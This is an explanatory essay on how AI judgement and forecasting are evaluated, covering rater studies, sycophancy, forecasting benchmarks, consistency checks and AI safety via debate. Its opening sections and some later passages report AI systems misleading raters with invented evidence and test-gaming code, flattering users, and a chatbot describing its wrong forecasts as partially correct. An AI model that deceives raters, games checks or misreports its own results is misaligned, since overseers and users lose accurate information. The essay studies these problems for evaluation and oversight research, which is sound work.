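Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in an ordinary training process. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training on human approval. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a computer program, and programming students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

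For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on careful judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They had seen the students check programs in much the same way.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval by raters (points) | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after | Raters' overall error rate, before and after |
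|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved of the models' answers more often, although the answers became hardly any more correct. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by about 24 percentage points in the reading task and 18 in programming. In one version of the reading task, raters were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

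Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the students' simple tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's attempt. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. Those models gave more right answers and misled raters far less when they were wrong, which suggests that the problem came from the reward and not the training method.

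Raters had only three minutes to judge answers about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words and parts of words). Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read that much, so raters had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small and are now old, and the figures don't show how often current chatbots mislead anyone. But many raters do work quickly, and visitors to an arena don't have to check anything before they vote.

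### Flattery

Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them, and training can turn this into sycophancy, a habit of telling users what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so freely that it endorsed clearly bad ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on good results from automatic tests and trials with a small number of users.

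*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, is the most thorough measurement of AI flattery published that year, and it covers models from more than one company. The researchers gave 11 language models people's accounts of their own behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did, including in cases that involved deception or harm. In experiments, people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more inclined to use the model again, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have kept the flattery. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have worked on the problem since.

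### How far raters can see

Even a careful and honest rater can reward only the quality they recognise. Return to the judge who picks the better answer, and suppose that they recognise the correct one with probability $c$ and otherwise guess. The machine's win rate becomes

$$W=\frac{1+c\,(m-h)}{2}.$$

If $c$ is zero, every machine wins half the time, so neither ranking machines by the raters' verdicts nor training on those verdicts can favour the more accurate one. Some of Wen's raters did worse than guessing, which corresponds to a negative $c$. More accurate machines would then lose more often.

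Using expert raters doesn't always help, because experts can share a mistake. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A panel of leading specialists would have given a low rating to an oracle that attributed most ulcers to a bacterium, although Barry Marshall and Robin Warren soon showed that this was right. Training a model on that panel's ratings would have taught it not to give the bacterial explanation.

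One reply is that people can often recognise an answer they could never have produced. Feigenbaum assumed this when he described an ultraintelligent computer's theories as new to every human and yet "rigorous upon explanation". The ulcer oracle could have told the specialists which tissue to examine and suggested a trial of antibiotics, which might have changed some of their minds. Better raters, more time and better tools would all raise $c$. Wen and colleagues themselves relied on extra time, since the correct answers in their reading task came from people with no time limit. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that people caught more faults in computer code when a model pointed out possible ones.

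It also helps to have raters judge an answer on separate criteria instead of giving a single verdict. For Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, 182 professionals in finance and law wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for each question, with negative points for harmful advice. Raters who work through such a list are less easily swayed by a confident tone. The criteria also showed that models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or unclear reasoning, which a simple preference might have hidden. Even so, two experts who applied them agreed only 79.6% of the time, and a list written in advance can't give credit for a consideration its writers missed.

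At an hour per comparison, as in GDPval, 100,000 comparisons would take one expert about 50 years of full-time work. Developers can pay for this more easily in a test than in training, where they have to use a reward model in place of the expert. The reply therefore seems right that the limit can move, and quite far on questions where a good explanation or a quick experiment exposes a mistake. It is weaker for the town deciding on its flood barrier, because experts could spend a year on the advice and still disagree about how to weigh protection from a rare disaster against spending on a school. Some researchers hope that a debate between two models would help judges in such cases.

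### Criteria beyond comparison with people

Others think comparing single answers is the wrong starting point. In *The next Turing tests* (*Science*, August 2026), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that the ideal of human-like intelligence still shapes how people think about AI, long after researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal measure. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by CHIA, a Cambridge research centre to which one of them belongs, describes three standpoints they would use instead.

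The first, diversity, concerns whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit a given role, rather than where it ranks on a single scale that runs up to human level and beyond. An oracle for drug interactions might need to be extremely reliable about doses but not witty. Partnership concerns whether people do better for working with the system over time, or lose skills and come to depend on it. A hospital could compare the prescriptions of doctors who had used the oracle for a year with those of doctors who hadn't, then repeat the comparison on a day when the oracle was unavailable. Systemicity concerns the effects on society as a whole. If every hospital consulted the same oracle, one mistake could reach patients everywhere, even if each doctor had rated its answers highly.

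These standpoints would reveal harms that a win rate misses. A flattering chatbot does well in a vote, but it would do badly if someone checked a month later whether its users had repaired their quarrels. But these standpoints are much harder to turn into a score, and a developer choosing between two versions of a model this week can't wait a year for the hospital's results.

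## Scoring an oracle against events: forecasting

Some questions of judgement eventually get a definite answer. In January, no fixed procedure settles whether a government will fall by the end of March, but by April everyone will know. A forecaster has to commit to an answer before anyone can check it, and people then score the answer against what happened. A confident tone or a flattering explanation doesn't affect the score, and a forecaster who predicts better than every expert gets a better score than any of them.

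Forecasting is therefore the cleanest test of judgement, provided that the forecasts are made before the events. Researchers often take a shortcut called backtesting, in which they ask a model about events that have already happened. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search may return an article written afterwards. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, reviewed several claims that models had matched the best human forecasters and found that most rested on backtests. In one backtest, a model narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 questions, but an informal attempt to repeat the result with other questions failed.

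### The Brier score

A forecast is usually a probability, and a single event can't show whether a probability was right. If an oracle gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. The usual remedy is to score many forecasts and take the average. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is

$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

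Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who reports 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who reports 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81, which averages 0.25. For any true chance $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other term is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so the best policy is to report the chance one actually believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, though the property can fail if the forecast itself affects the event. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between $p$ and $o$, then for an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so forecasters would score better by exaggerating.

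Luck strongly affects scores over a few questions. When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% has a 70% chance of getting a better score than one who honestly says 70%. It takes about 84 independent questions like this before the honest forecaster's expected average lead is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

A low score can also come from easy questions. If only 10% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without reading the questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six language models with a constant forecast of this sort, using questions from the betting site Polymarket. On events from mid-2025 onwards, the constant forecast scored about 0.216 and the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Newer versions did no better than older ones. This small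 advantage may be overstated, because some of the models were trained on data from after the start of that period. But the models could not look anything up, whereas the systems that now compete with the best human forecasters do a lot of research first.

Cassi AI, a company whose system has topped one of the main rankings, uses software that breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant material. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final number. Combining forecasts removes some individual errors, as with Condorcet's advisers. Many developers also correct for habitual overconfidence or underconfidence. If events that a system rates as 80% likely happen only 70% of the time, its developer can lower such forecasts. Metaculus found that such a correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no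 questions by 0.016.

A good forecasting score may come more from research than from what people ordinarily call judgement. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. The forecaster still thinks that AI generally has worse judgement than people, but has come to believe that human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do. That seems plausible. For someone who needs the forecast, it matters little whether judgement or analysis produced it, except on questions where there is little to look up.

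### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose measured records place them among the most accurate human forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where a price or an average shows the crowd's forecast. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.

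The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024. AI systems have since answered other questions, which may have been easier or harder, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market gave 80% to something that didn't happen, the market's score is 0.64. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.49, which gives an adjusted score of −0.15. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

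To make the results easier to read, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all the questions and converts the total, $B$, to an index:

$$100\,(1-\sqrt{B}).$$

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets about 50. Dominus (2026) works through the superforecasters' result in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark. On the 57 settled market questions from their round, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which is 75.6 on the index.

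In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions alone. The institute considered this significant because market questions often concern novel, one-off events. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, but those questions reward looking up large amounts of data, which software does well.

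The test of whether Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the other named systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is strong evidence of a difference, but with only 57 settled market questions on the human side, the tests could easily miss a real gap in either direction. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than they fit AI outperforming people, so by its own reading, ForecastBench had not shown superhuman judgement.

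### A baseline from 2024

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems which improve every month had caught up with human forecasts made two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Research from the project that first identified superforecasters found that teams consistently beat individuals.

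The company also doubts that the market questions test much judgement, since the institute's examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), adds that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do.

Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the result. The institute had asked them when AI would beat the benchmark, and their median answer was 2028. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), one pointed out that if enough AI systems took the test, a system would eventually pass by chance.

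Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main point is sound. The comparison shows that AI systems forecast about as well as individual superforecasters did in one exercise in 2024, and a team that updates its forecasts would probably have set a higher standard. The institute had conceded part of this in its July announcement, where it said that the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that if the new round resembled the old one, it would provide a more recent baseline without fixing the design.

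Another difficulty with a new round is that human forecasters now use AI too. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%. Testing superforecasters with such tools would fairly measure what people can currently achieve, but not human judgement on its own.

### Beating the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. A system could therefore do fairly well by repeating that price. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, which Good Judgment takes as a sign of copying. Superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

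Dominus proposes judging every entrant by how much it adds to the market price. In August 2026, submitting the price shown would have scored 70.9 on the index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. The institute's simple test models scored about 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, less than they would have scored by copying it. The low score without the price is discouraging for anyone who wants to ask a plain chatbot about something nobody is betting on, although the test models were simpler than Cassi's system.

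Dominus also tested 527 entrants on their settled market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. These counts come from one anonymous author's public code, and it would be best to rerun it before relying on them.

The calculation compares the 442 with the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes them as losing to the earlier price they were shown. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the one shown. When Dominus asked about this choice, the institute answered that entrants with search tools could be expected to match the newer price. That is reasonable, but an entrant could improve on the price it was shown and still count as losing. On the published index, 69 of 273 entrants scored above the price shown, though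 there was no test of how many were lucky.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the later price, and each would pass a test if that were the only test run. Dominus thinks it is fair to test them separately because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reason is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's standard from the start, but less so for Cassi, because the institute had singled out its system for doing well on largely the same questions.

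About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves even an excellent forecaster little room for improvement. Football matches are less predictable. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four chatbots with web search to forecast all 104 matches about a day before each began. The chatbots gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. Each score is the sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes, so the scores are higher than ordinary Brier scores. A forecaster who gave each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667.

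| Forecaster | Score (lower is better) | Most likely outcome was right |
|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 66.4% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 68.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 65.4% |

No chatbot beat the market, but the best came so close that 104 matches are too few to show a difference in accuracy. The four chatbots chose the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches, and their probabilities followed the market's almost exactly, including Gemini's, even though it mentioned betting odds in only 12% of its explanations. Gemini may have reached similar numbers independently, using public information about the teams' form and injuries that the market also reflects.

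Each chatbot also placed imaginary bets. Three of the four lost money when they bet against the market's favourite, and Grok, the exception, made only five such bets. After the matches, Ding and colleagues told the chatbots the scores and asked them to assess their own forecasts. These assessments seem too unreliable to replace scoring the forecasts against the results. When the outcome it had rated most likely didn't happen, ChatGPT called its forecast wrong only 36% of the time and more often called it partially correct. Gemini called such forecasts wrong 86% of the time.

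The *Financial Times* found something similar when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market forecasts. It also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. For example, it says they gave a 100% chance to a cut in September 2025, when the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but the Brier scores were so close (0 for the superforecasters and about 0.006 for the market) that this one meeting is almost no evidence of who forecasts better.

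An oracle that only matches the market can still be useful for questions that nobody is betting on, if its skill carries over to them. But where a market price exists, anyone can look it up, so an oracle has to beat that price to tell them anything new.

### Tournament ranks and professional forecasters

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and its questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. According to the Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on it.

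The runner-up was Mantic, a London company. Antipov reports that early in the tournament Mantic's system gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the average entrant gave him about 30%. He won, so those forecasts score 0.36 and 0.49. Both rated him more likely to lose, but Mantic's was clearly better, and a forecaster rises in the table by gaining advantages like this over many questions.

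The Cup is good evidence that AI systems can compete with keen human forecasters on live questions, where backtesting errors can't inflate their scores. Those forecasters are not necessarily the best in the world, however. The Cup is weaker evidence about which entrant is best, because when hundreds of people and bots compete, the winner usually has both skill and luck. Preseen's system, for example, came third in the spring Cup but outside the top five in the next one.

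A rank also depends on who else took part. In the spring Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130, which put it in the top 3%. But it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Betting profits have the same weakness as ranks. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. This is impressive, but the best records among a very large number of traders will always include some lucky ones.

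Metaculus makes a more careful comparison in a series called FutureEval. Each season, developers enter bots, and professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus answer some of the same questions. Metaculus then compares a team of the best bots with a team of the professionals. The score is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a gap of one point means a difference of about 1% in the probability given to what happened. A negative number means the bots did worse.

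| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027, based on the progress of models with a standard prompt. Its specially built bots had nearly caught up by the spring. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in scores that season runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals may have been slightly ahead or slightly behind.

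Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, even though AIs took the top two places in the Cup. The strength of the human opponents probably explains part of the difference, and the choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so someone who picked a bot without checking its record could not have expected professional accuracy.

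Together with ForecastBench, these results suggest that by late 2026 the best AI systems forecast events over a few months about as well as very good human forecasters. They don't show that any system is reliably better, which superhuman judgement would require. But the bots closed most of a large gap in about a year, so such evidence may come soon.

### Adding a person to the forecast

Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI and keeps people involved in all its client work, but adding human judgement doesn't always improve a forecast. Felipe Csaszar and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) asked language models and experienced businesspeople to predict which new ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while fundraising was still under way. The best model beat the people, and adding human judgement to its predictions made them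 less accurate.

Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose a model's forecasts miss the true chances by a mean squared error of $a$ and a person's by $b$, and that their errors are independent. If we average the two forecasts, the mean squared error becomes

$$\frac{a+b}{4}.$$

This is smaller than $a$ only if $b$ is less than $3a$. Averaging in a person who is somewhat less accurate than the model still reduces the error, because some of the person's and the model's errors cancel out, but averaging in someone much less accurate increases it. Giving the person less weight would help, but choosing the weight requires knowing how accurate they are.

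The Michigan result is therefore a warning against adding just anyone's opinion to a model's forecasts. The businesspeople were not proven forecasters, and crowdfunding is a narrow field. Superforecasters should still improve the model's forecasts if their errors are about as large as the model's and not too closely correlated with them.

### What would happen if

Most decisions depend on conditional forecasts. A town council deciding whether to build a flood barrier, for example, wants to know how likely a flood is with the barrier and without it. Events can settle only one of these forecasts, because the town will either build the barrier or not.

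In November 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten described conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute about what AI forecasters still can't do, or haven't been shown to do. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

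Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead a council. Suppose half of all river towns are at high risk of flooding. Without a barrier, a high-risk town has a 50% chance of a flood in the next decade and a low-risk town 5%, and a barrier halves either figure. Towns at high risk build one 80% of the time, the others 20% of the time. Then

$$P(\text{flood}\mid\text{barrier}) = 0.8\times 0.25+0.2\times 0.025 = 20.5\%,$$
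$$P(\text{flood}\mid\text{no barrier}) = 0.2\times 0.5+0.8\times 0.05 = 14\%.$$

If an oracle's only information about each town were whether it had a flood barrier, it would be right to forecast more floods in towns with barriers. But a council that decided against building one because of that forecast would face twice the flood risk it would have with a barrier. The council needs a causal forecast of how much the barrier itself would change the risk.

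Including more facts in the condition can bring a forecast closer to a causal one. If the condition states whether a town is at high risk, the oracle will correctly forecast that a barrier halves the danger. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, too many to ask a person about but manageable for software. At least one company does something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. The method fails if the condition leaves out a fact that affects both the decision and the outcome.

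Researchers can't rerun a town's history without its barrier, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. By repeating this many times, they can measure the effect of the change and compare it with an AI's forecast. A game is much simpler than a town, but the experiment could at least show whether a system mistakes associations for causes.

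### AI progress and the distant future

According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. These are seven famous mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis. The superforecasters who expected AI to beat ForecastBench in 2028 probably underestimated its speed too, since the institute announced likely parity less than five months after publishing that estimate.

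Some experts see nothing unusual in this, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Forecasts about AI also tend to be wrong together, so what look like many separate failures may share a single cause. Others suspect that the usual method is at fault. Good forecasters generally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works badly if progress keeps accelerating. The two explanations imply different forecasts for next year, and it may take a few more years of results to choose between them. Telling an AI to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because, according to the institute's staff, it then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out the consequences.

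Forecasts over decades are even harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a system built by the company FutureSearch, which took about five minutes to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% and gave sensible reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that fifty years of work on vaccines had failed. In 2040 the forecast will score either 0.0049 or 0.8649, and neither result will show whether 7% was the right number. Finding out would take many such forecasts and a long wait, and the system would be obsolete by then.

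Success at forecasting a few months ahead is only a limited guide to success over longer periods. A study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, but even skilled forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they predict. One of Mantic's forecasters thinks people keep an advantage over AI on questions that run for years, although AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

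An ideal experiment would remove all information about recent decades from a model, then ask it to predict what happened in them. As with backtesting, it is hard to make sure that none of the information remains. Until the outcomes are known, people can check long-range forecasts only indirectly, for instance by looking for contradictions between them.

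## Checking judgement when no outcome will settle the question

Many questions that people might put to an oracle, unlike a forecast about 2040, can never be scored against an outcome. No later event shows whether a court read a contract correctly, or whether a town was right to build a flood barrier instead of a school. Sometimes the decision itself makes a prediction impossible to check. If a court jails a suspect because an oracle predicts that he will commit another crime, nobody finds out what he would have done on bail.

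### Examining a better judge

Suppose a lawyer tries out an oracle on several hundred yes-or-no questions of law and finds that they agree on 74% of them. If their mistakes are independent, she would expect this result if the oracle were right 90% of the time and she were right 80% of the time, because the chance that both are right or both are wrong is

$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.2=0.74.$$

She would expect the same agreement rate if she were right 90% of the time and the oracle 80%, so she can't use it to work out which of them is the better judge. When they disagree, she will probably think the oracle made the mistake.

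A third judge could break the tie. One who is right 70% of the time would agree with the better of the two on 66% of the questions and with the other on 62%. But this works only if the third judge's mistakes are independent as well. A colleague of the lawyer with the same training might side with the lawyer even if the oracle were better.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that people can tell from the results of games that a chess program plays better than any human, even though they can't tell whether a particular move was right. Law has no equivalent final score, so the paper suggests looking for sets of answers that cannot all be correct. This is possible without knowing the correct answer to any single question.

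### Answers that cannot all be right

Suppose an oracle gives a 60% chance that landlords will challenge a new rent law in court (event A). It gives a 50% chance that the court will strike the law down if they do (event B, given A), and a 40% chance that both will happen. By the rules of probability, the last figure should be

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)=0.6\times 0.5=0.3.$$

At least one of the three answers must be wrong, and we can know this before the court rules. Someone who traded bets with the oracle at its own odds could guarantee a profit of ten cents on every one-dollar bet that both events will happen. The inconsistency doesn't show which answer is wrong, because either lowering the 40% to 30% or raising the 60% to 80% would remove it.

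Passing the check proves much less than failing it. An oracle that answered 90%, 90% and 81% would pass even if the landlords did not intend to go to court.

The same idea applies whenever a relation $R$ between questions forces a relation $S$ between their correct answers. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to question $x$, its answers are consistent when

$$R(x_1,x_2,\dots)\implies S\big(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots\big).$$

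Fluri and colleagues tried this on the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela usually gave such positions similar values, but in rare cases, rotating or mirroring a position changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. A genetic algorithm that searched for such failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Even a novice could see that these evaluations were wrong, yet Leela is far stronger than any human player. So a failed check exposes a mistake in particular answers, but doesn't show that people would judge better overall.

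Language models did much worse. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't, the two answers added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Instructing it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%. But GPT-4 then became slightly less consistent when the researchers reworded a question, so the instruction had improved its results on the targeted check without making it more consistent in general.

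They also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after altering each suspect's criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it when his record was made worse. These decisions are irrational. But passing this check doesn't show good judgement, because a model that refused bail to everyone would pass.

Passing consistency checks can be some evidence of accuracy. Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) that more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. That link could weaken once developers train models to be consistent.

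Similar checks work on models that judge other models' answers, which developers often use in place of human raters. Researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University changed the presentation of answers by rewriting them as comprehensive lists. GPT-4o then reversed its choice of the better answer in 39.4% of cases, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). GPT-4o is an old model, but the result is a warning against relying on another model to judge an oracle.

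### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Consistency checks can expose a mistake but can't supply the right answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that might do both. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes.

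The proposal rests on the claim that, in such a game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose one model claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but the model must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to 80,000, at least one is false. The model's opponent points to a false one, the model divides that half again, and so on. After 20 rounds only one number remains. The judge can therefore catch the lie by checking the addition in each round and then doing one easy test of whether the last number is prime.

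Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With perfect players and enough rounds, a judge who can perform only fairly short calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took an astronomically long time. A judge who could only check one model's proof could settle only questions whose answers have short proofs.

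Everyday arguments can take the same form. In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped at any earlier statement, the person might have chosen wrongly. It should end when one side can say nothing more that would change the person's mind, which can happen long before anyone has listed all the advantages of both places.

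In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a difficulty with debate, in which a dishonest model makes an argument with so many steps that neither side can tell which one is false. The honest model may have good evidence that the conclusion is wrong and still lose because it can't point to the faulty step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness in the original theory, which could require an impossible amount of computation from the honest side. It presents debates that an honest model can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses far more. These are proofs about computations, though, and a legal argument rarely divides neatly into steps that someone can check.

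### How debate has worked in practice

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The models could quote from the text, and software checked the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, up from 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues found the reverse when they trained a single model to win approval.

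Consultancy is closer to how people use oracles now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. But in these experiments the researchers assign the adviser a wrong answer half the time. A good oracle should be wrong much less often, so the results are better evidence of how well a judge can resist a misleading adviser than of how useful advice usually is.

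Khan's judges also had an unusual disadvantage, since they couldn't read the story. A court can normally read the statute that the lawyers are arguing about. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate has often made no difference when nothing is hidden from the judge. In its own tests on programming and logic problems, one model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims.

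Debate had no effect for two combinations of models. In these, the critic was no better than the judge, and after receiving the criticism, the judge did far less checking of its own and treated the criticism as testimony. In the debates that did help, a single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This is useful for anyone who wants a quick check, but it also suggests that these judges gained little from the long exchanges that, in theory, make debate powerful.

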